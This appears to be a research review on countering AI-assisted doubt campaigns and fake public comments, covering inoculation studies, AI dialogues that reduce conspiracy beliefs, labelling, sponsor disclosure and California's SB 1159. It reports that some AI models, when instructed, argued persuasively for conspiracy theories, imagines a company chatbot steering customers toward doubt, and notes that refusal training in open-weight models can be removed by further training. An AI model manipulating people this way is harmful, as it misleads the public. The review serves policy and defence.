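The effects on policy views were small. In the first experiment, average support for climate policy was 3.50 on a five-point scale after the misleading article alone and 3.53 with the inoculation. Cook and colleagues measured everything in a single survey, so the experiments can't show whether the protection lasts a week. Other researchers have tested short inoculation videos on much larger audiences, but mainly to see whether viewers could recognise manipulative techniques, which is a different skill from judging the evidence on a particular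 harm.

Inoculation against fake public opinion may not last long. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2020), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, showed 2,353 people pro-Russian astroturfing comments and tested three kinds of inoculation against them. Only the kind that refuted the same arguments readers were about to see worked, and its protection was short-lived. In a companion study, according to a University of Passau summary, a few such comments were enough to bias readers' impressions of public opinion.

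A health agency has to predict its opponents' arguments to refute them in advance. LLMs could make this harder by producing new arguments faster than anyone can prepare replies. But doubt campaigns are fairly predictable. The tobacco and oil industries both demanded more certainty than the evidence could provide, so an agency proposing to restrict a chemical can guess that its opponents will do the same. It would still have to repeat its warning about this tactic throughout a months-long consultation.

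Critics of inoculation also worry that it makes people suspicious of everything. Suppose someone reads ten accurate articles and ten misleading ones, and believes eight of the accurate ones and five of the misleading. After an inoculation, they believe six accurate articles and three misleading ones. An experimenter who tested only the misleading articles would record a success, but the reader is no better at telling the two apart. A doubt campaigner might welcome this result, since a public that distrusts all experts is less likely to demand action.

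Cook and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring. Among people who read the balanced article, inoculation lowered trust in the contrarian scientists from 3.38 to 3.20 on a five-point scale and left trust in climate scientists almost unchanged. But in the petition experiment, people who read only the inoculation estimated expert agreement at 50.4%, about four percentage points below the control group. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance, but the experiment is also too small to rule out a real harmful effect.

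Companies can use inoculation as well. A chemical maker could warn its customers that activists will soon cite a few alarming studies out of context, then show them one weak study. If the later studies were sound, the warning would make people resist accurate information.

### Talking people out of a false belief

An LLM can respond to each reason a person has for believing something false, which a general message can't do. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this approach on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and the evidence that convinced them, then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo that took about eight minutes. The AI was instructed to persuade them that the theory was wrong, except in the control group, where it discussed an unrelated topic.

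In the first of two experiments, the AI lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation on a 100-point scale. Belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory with the AI and by 1% in the control group. Afterwards, 27% of the treatment group no longer leaned towards believing their theory, compared with 2% of the control group. The second experiment found a 12.3-point difference.

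The researchers recontacted participants from the first experiment after ten days and two months, and found no significant rebound in belief. About 14% didn't complete the follow-up, but the effect would still be 12.7 points even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs. The effect was much more durable than the political persuasion Hackenburg and colleagues measured, most of which had disappeared after five to ten months, although their later follow-up makes the two results hard to compare.

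The effect was weaker, about six points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview. It was stronger among those who trusted AI and institutions more, but a doubt campaign's most committed supporters may trust neither.

In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern, a notice warning readers of possible problems in a paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis had applied the screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The main analyses covered 2,044 people and still showed a reduction in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according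 to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The errors therefore don't seem to threaten the main finding.

Later experiments tested what makes the conversations work. *Just the facts* tested eight versions on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. An AI that addressed each person's own claim reduced their confidence in it more than a simple statement that it was wrong. Adapting the arguments to people's values worked no better than adapting the information.

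Comparing these effects directly with those of a consensus message is misleading. The first conspiracy experiment's effect was 1.15 standard deviations, over ten times the consensus message's effect on belief that humans cause climate change. But everyone in the conspiracy study already believed a theory, so their answers varied less than the general public's would, which makes the same change larger when measured in standard deviations. They also had more room to change their views, since most people in the 27-country study already accepted climate science.

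The effect of AI conversations on scientific doubt is less clear. Costello and colleagues cite experiments in which LLMs addressed scepticism about climate change and vaccines. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims. Participants who already accepted the scientific consensus, were younger, or were familiar with ChatGPT tended to find the information more credible. These correlations do not show that the answers changed anyone's mind, but they suggest that people who reject the consensus may be the least inclined to accept correction.

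A doubt campaigner's claims may also be harder to rebut than a conspiracy theory. An honest AI can answer the chemtrails theory by explaining why jets leave trails. If a campaigner correctly says that the evidence against a chemical comes from small studies, the AI has to agree and then explain why the evidence might still justify a restriction.

The same AI software can argue for either side, depending on its instructions. In the team's 2026 experiments, AI conversation promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. A manufacturer could therefore put a chatbot on its website that answers worried customers patiently, with plenty of facts, and always steers them towards doubt. In the same experiments, people's trust in AI increased after they talked to a model promoting a conspiracy, slightly more than after they talked to one debunking it. Being misled by a chatbot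 won't necessarily make people more careful, especially if they don't realise it happened.

The same experiments showed that a second, corrective conversation can reverse the effect. One participant rated the claim that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour at 49 out of 100. The rating rose to 99 after GPT-4o argued for the claim, then fell to 10 after GPT-4o corrected its false claims in another conversation. That case is extreme, but on average participants also ended up slightly more sceptical than they began.

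This is good evidence that people can recover from AI-written persuasion, but the correction had unusual advantages. The researchers knew what each participant had heard, told them immediately that the AI had misled them, and had it rebut the false claims one by one. A health agency rarely knows what a particular person has read. If a campaign relied on accurate but selectively chosen studies, the AI would also have few false claims to rebut and would have to supply the studies the campaign had left out.

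### Labelling AI text and naming the sponsor

An "AI-generated" label describes how a message was made, but it doesn't identify who wanted people to read it, as a sponsor disclosure does. Knowing that a machine is talking doesn't seem to protect people much. Costello, Pennycook and Rand told participants they would be talking to an AI, and the conversations still changed their beliefs. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with an AI that argued against it. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the effect didn't depend on whether people perceived the AI as a machine or a person.

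If people respond mainly to the arguments, labelling an article as AI-written will probably do little to make it less persuasive. But these experiments tested live conversations that corrected false beliefs, so they are only indirect evidence about labels on articles and adverts. Labels might work better on people who distrust AI, who responded less to the AI in the 2024 study.

If labelling text as AI-generated did make people sceptical, accurate messages from honest people who use AI would become less persuasive too. Campaigners who used a human writer or hid their use of AI would avoid the label, and readers might wrongly take its absence as a sign of honesty.

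The theoretical case for naming the sponsor is better. If the officials in Weatherall and colleagues' model saw a cigarette company's name, they would have reason to suspect that they were getting only selected studies.

There is also some indirect evidence from psychology that a known motive can make people more cautious. Cook and colleagues cite research in which people who knew a company's bad reputation tended to see its charitable work as self-interested. In another study they cite, people who were suspicious of the US government's motives for invading Iraq were less likely to believe false reports about the war that had later been retracted. Neither study tested whether naming a sponsor makes people more cautious about a misleading scientific claim. The false-balance study reported by Northwestern University is less encouraging, because the contrarian view had the same effect whatever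 its source.

Disclosure also depends on readers noticing the name and knowing what it means. Most people would recognise Philip Morris, but viewers can infer very little from the name Build American AI about who is paying. A useful disclosure would have to name the company or person who supplied the money.

Researchers could test AI labels and sponsor disclosure by giving people the same misleading article with one, the other, both or neither. They should also include an accurate article, to see whether either measure helps readers tell the two articles apart or only makes them believe both less.

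### How the measures compare

| Measure | Best evidence | Size | Duration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus message | Većkalov and colleagues, 27 countries | 0.47 standard deviations on perceived agreement, 0.02 on policy support | Days to weeks for perceived agreement | Needs a real consensus and barely changes policy support |
| Inoculation against misleading science | Cook and colleagues, two US online experiments | About 7 points on perceived agreement | Not tested | May increase general distrust |
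| Inoculation against astroturfing | Zerback and colleagues and the companion study | Limited, with one of three versions working | Short | Has to anticipate the arguments |
| AI conversation against a false belief | Costello and colleagues, two US online experiments | 12 to 17 points, or about 20% | At least two months | People have to take part, and either side can use it |
| AI correction after AI persuasion | Costello and colleagues, US online experiments | 15 to 19 points | Measured immediately | The researchers knew exactly what to correct |
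| "AI-generated" label | *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, indirect | Perceiving the speaker as an AI made no difference | Unknown | Unrelated to whether a claim is true |
| Naming the sponsor | Research on company reputations, indirect | Unknown | Unknown | Readers have to notice and recognise the name |

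## What can agencies, journals, platforms and AI companies do?

Consensus messages and inoculation rely on each reader to reject misleading claims. Agencies, journals and platforms can instead change what they accept, and AI companies can change what their models will write. Hardly anyone has tested these measures properly. The best evidence is for training a model to resist misleading requests, but a campaign can avoid that safeguard by using a different model. The new laws on public comments are mostly reasonable guesses about what will work.

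### Substance and volume

The Administrative Procedure Act requires US federal agencies to consider the "relevant matter presented" in comments, not the number of comments, and courts expect agencies to answer any comment that raises a significant issue.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, addressed mass comments in its 2021 recommendation *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*. It deliberately left open how much weight agencies should give the number of comments, and two law professors argued about this in statements attached to the recommendation.

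Richard Pierce thought the number of comments should have no influence on rulemaking. Commenters aren't a representative sample of the public, and the mistaken belief that rulemaking is a vote motivates comment campaigns. In the net neutrality proceeding, broadband companies paid consultants $8.2 million to generate comments.

Nina Mendelson agreed that rulemaking isn't a vote, but pointed out that many rules depend partly on values. In the early 2000s the Coast Guard set up zones for live-fire practice on the Great Lakes, which it considered justified and low-risk, but it eventually abandoned the plan. Mendelson thinks a serious effort to get comments would have revealed public resistance. She would treat a large number of comments as a "yellow flag", a reason to find out what people think.

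This seems right for a board that has to weigh household costs against health, provided that somebody does find out. But reporters and politicians quote the raw total long before anyone checks it, so people have a reason to fake it, whatever the law requires.

Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the public comment count on Regulations.gov, the federal comment website, without writing extra comments. The form had a box for the number of people a submission represented, and any figure up to 999,999 was added to the total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on one docket, where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, has since removed the box. It didn't correct the old totals, so a maintenance order for a single Airbus model still shows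 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that somebody inflated that figure, but they can't think of another explanation.

### The federal proposals

ACUS recommended that agencies use software to group identical comments, let organisers file one comment with many signatures, and add a test such as a CAPTCHA to check that the commenter is human. It also recommended letting people have a comment removed or anonymised if someone else had filed it in their name. That last measure is sensible, but it relies on victims searching a docket they may never have heard of.

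The advice to flag computer-generated comments is outdated. In June 2021, ACUS could assume that such comments would usually contain little useful information for an agency. Today, most of the flagged comments could easily come from honest people who used an LLM to help them write.

ACUS has reopened the subject. It advertised for consultants in April 2026, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026), and Marcum and Paine mention that in October it requested public input on how agencies process comments. New recommendations probably won't come soon.

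A House bill, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), would go further by requiring agencies to label mass comments and to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment. The bill went to the House oversight committee in July, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 9643* (2026) lists no progress since.

The bill defines mass comments as organised submissions that are "identical, or substantively identical", which could miss a campaign that uses an LLM to vary its arguments. It would also let agencies publish a single sample of a mass comment with a count beside it. This would tidy the docket but hinder outside investigators. The Dutch journalists who exposed Philip Morris's letter-writing tool needed tens of thousands of published comments to do so.

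### Checking the crowd

A verified portal makes commenters confirm an email address, a phone number or a legal identity. The European Commission's website already has such checks. They may well have kept crude bots out of the tobacco consultation, but they couldn't stop real people from sending arguments that Philip Morris's tool had written.

Stricter checks also exclude more people. Most people can confirm an email address, but a passport check would shut out many undocumented migrants, as well as workers who will report a hazard only if their employer can't find out. A CAPTCHA avoids this by testing whether the commenter is human without asking for a name, but AI systems can now solve many CAPTCHAs.

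Rate limits cap the number of comments from one network address in a given period. They would have slowed whoever sent the British vaping responses, which came from a small number of addresses. But a campaign with 67 addresses could file 20,000 comments in a month by sending ten a day from each, and it can rent far more addresses. Rate limits could also block genuine comments, because everyone in a library or a care home may share one address. There seem to be no published trials of rate limits in consultations.

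Random checks of authorship are the most direct way to address false attribution, but there is little evidence of how well they work in practice. Southern California's air district got only five replies, enough to reveal a problem but not to measure its size. A proper check of 400 comments, at an hour each, would take one employee ten weeks. That is practical for a rule affecting 17 million people, but perhaps not for a town council. The check needn't exclude anybody, as long as the agency uses the results to judge the whole batch and doesn't delete comments from people who don't answer the phone.

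Agencies can also ask commenters to say who paid for or drafted their submission. The UK government asks respondents to its tobacco consultations to declare links to the industry, and OSHA asked people who submitted scientific evidence on silica dust in 2013 to disclose their funding. Commenters can lie, but a specific false answer is easier to investigate than no answer. The question keeps hardly anyone from commenting. The bigger risk is that officials will dismiss sound work because of its sponsor, as they might have done with Exxon's climate projections, most of which were accurate.

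Members of a representative citizen panel are chosen at random rather than selecting themselves, so a campaign can't pack it with supporters. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and the next year about two-thirds of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The match is encouraging, though the assembly may have influenced the voters, and it wasn't designed to test resistance to organised doubt.

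Panels exclude people who can't spare several weekends, and they can easily miss a small group with a lot at stake. If one person in 1,000 lives beside a chemical plant, a random panel of 100 has about a 90% chance of including none of those residents. An agency would still have to hear from them separately.

### California's ban on AI commenters

California's SB 1159 is the most direct legal response so far. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), which reproduces the final text. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) lists no roll-call votes against it.

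Under the new law, AI systems, autonomous agents and robots don't count as a "person" or "member of the public" in seven state laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking, environmental review and the coast. Corporations still count as persons under several of those laws.

It is unclear what this definition will change. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out in *SB 1159* (2026) that no agency was treating chatbots as people in the first place. A deceptive campaign also files its comments under human names, so the definition helps only once someone has established that no human was involved.

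Two amendments from June 2026 matter more. One lets people use AI, including assistive technology, for their own dealings with government, provided the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". This protects someone who asks an LLM to tidy up a letter, but it's less clear whether it protects a reporter who uses AI to request the same records from all 58 California counties in an afternoon.

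The other amendment forbids knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted an agency, for example by sending an AI-written letter in the name of a neighbour who never agreed to it. The section sets no penalty. CiviClick, the firm behind the campaign that helped inspire the bill, denies using AI in it. If that is true, the new section wouldn't apply even to the emails whose supposed senders disowned them. Older laws might, since New York's attorney general obtained penalties from firms that had supplied fake net neutrality comments without a law about AI.

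The bill's supporters described that campaign more confidently than the evidence allows. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026) quotes a letter in which associations of California cities and counties wrote that a consultant had used AI to generate 20,000 emails and that "many" of the supposed senders knew nothing about them, but the air district had only three denials from supposed senders.

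Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They mainly objected that officials had no clear criteria for deciding whether a comment came from a human, and that deciding accurately would mean prying into commenters' lives. Californians can comment at local meetings anonymously or under an alias. The First Amendment Coalition also feared that an agency could declare an inconvenient records requester to be an AI and ignore the request. Both groups argued that existing law allowed agencies to narrow excessive requests.

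The personal-use amendment addresses only part of this. Agencies may use the verification tools that large AI developers must provide, but the 2024 law requiring those tools covers only audio, images and video, and most public comments are text. Unless a developer's tool also handles text, officials will have to rely on commercial detectors or their own suspicions, and an anonymous commenter who writes like a chatbot may have trouble proving that a person wrote the comment.

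SB 1159 fills a gap in California's earlier bot law, which forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. The earlier law does not cover a bot that poses as a worried homeowner and writes to an air-quality board, but SB 1159 may make this illegal. Neither law covers a bot that tells people on social media that a chemical's risks are exaggerated, as long as it is not selling anything.

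In *Bill to Stop AI Bots from Flooding Public Comment Moves Forward*, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, the bill's author, says, "Public comment is not for sale in California." But a company can still pay for a comment campaign if real people agree to send the letters.

### Making sponsors disclose themselves

Disclosure laws target hidden sponsors directly, whether or not they use AI. In the US, federal lobbyists must register and report their clients. But the Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts comments filed in a public proceeding, and it generally doesn't cover spending to urge the public to contact officials. A campaign to spread doubt can therefore use both methods without reporting a client.

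The Supreme Court requires most outside groups that file a brief in somebody else's case to state whether one of the parties helped write or pay for it. Agencies could require the same statement from organisations that submit studies or run comment campaigns.

Some practical evidence suggests that disclosure reveals sponsors. Election filings let reporters name major donors to the super PAC Leading the Future, but not the donors behind nonprofits such as Build American AI. It is less certain that officials or voters change their minds once they know who paid.

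Free-speech law limits what disclosure laws can require. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that Alabama couldn't force the NAACP to hand over its membership list, when exposure could have put members' jobs or safety at risk. In 1995 it struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, and in 2021 it rejected California's demand that charities give the state the names of their major donors. But it has upheld disclosure requirements for paid lobbyists and election spenders. So a law that makes a company report spending $100,000 on a comment campaign would probably fare better in court than one that makes every commenter give a name.

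### What AI companies can control

A developer can train its model to refuse to write misleading arguments. GPT-5.2 resisted in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiment, which shows that this can work, but a campaigner could have used one of the three models that complied. Selective arguments about real studies are also harder for a model to recognise as misleading than a story about chemtrails.

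The evidence for usage bans is much weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on the accounts they close, which show that they enforce their rules at least sometimes, but not how many operators escaped notice or came back with a new account or another company's model. A strict ban on lobbying, such as OpenAI's, could also hurt a small charity more than a manufacturer that can afford lobbyists.

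Anyone can download and run open-weight models, which limits what these company rules can achieve, as Musser's cost estimates showed. Even if the developer has trained such a model to refuse requests, a user can often remove the refusals by training the model further.

Provenance rules require content to carry a record of how it was made. California requires AI developers with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden data in the images, audio and video their systems produce. Large platforms will have to display provenance data from early 2027. Governor Newsom also signed a ban on deleting digital watermarks (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). These rules could help expose an AI-generated photograph of a rally that never took place, but they do little about written comments and don't reveal who paid for the content.

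### Platforms and journals

Platforms regularly announce removing networks of fake accounts, but the number removed is a better measure of effort than of results. There is better evidence on how well platforms could find such accounts. Schoch and colleagues found a false positive rate of about 1% in one comparison, but even that is too high for automatic removal, because a platform would ban about 10,000 of every million honest users. Somebody therefore has to review the cases. It is also unclear how much removal reduces the effect on people who have already read the posts.

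Many journals now refuse to list an AI as an author and ask authors to disclose how they used AI. These policies rely largely on authors' honesty, and someone who invents a study will presumably also lie about using AI. The policies also don't bind journals that accept AI authors, such as the one that published the Grok climate paper.

Asking for the underlying data works better. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist who screened clinical trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, reported in 2021 that he found false data in 44% of the trials for which he had individual patients' records, but in only 2% of the others. Some of the gap arose because he was more likely to ask for the records when he already had doubts. An LLM can also help someone fake these records, though convincing records are harder to produce than a convincing summary. Patient privacy may make it hard for honest researchers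 to share records, so journals would need a secure way to inspect them.

### Ranking the measures

The ranking below puts measured results first, even where the measure is easy to evade.

| Measure | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested** | | |
| Training models to resist misleading requests | Randomised experiments on conspiracy theories | Campaigns can choose another model |
| Inspecting a study's raw data | Comparison of trials at one journal | Editors asked for data selectively |
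| Finding coordinated accounts | Tests on dozens of known campaigns | Nobody has shown how much removal changes beliefs |
| **Used, but barely measured** | | |
| Filtering responses by how someone completed the form | One large British consultation | Outsiders can't fully check the results |
| Funding disclosure | Reporters have traced some donors | Nonprofits and comment campaigns can escape it |
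| Random authorship checks | Five replies in Southern California | Needs answers from nearly everyone sampled |
| Verified portals | The European Commission's website | Real people can send a company's text |
| AI companies' usage bans | The companies' own reports | Open-weight models |
| **Plausible for this purpose** | | |
| Citizen panels | Used for other purposes | Can miss small affected groups |
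| Conflict-of-interest questions | Some agencies already ask them | People can lie |
| Rate limits | No published trials found | Cheap to evade |
| SB 1159 | Signed in September 2026 | No stated penalty for false representation |
| Provenance rules | Legal duties, with no measured effect on doubt campaigns | Mostly don't cover text |
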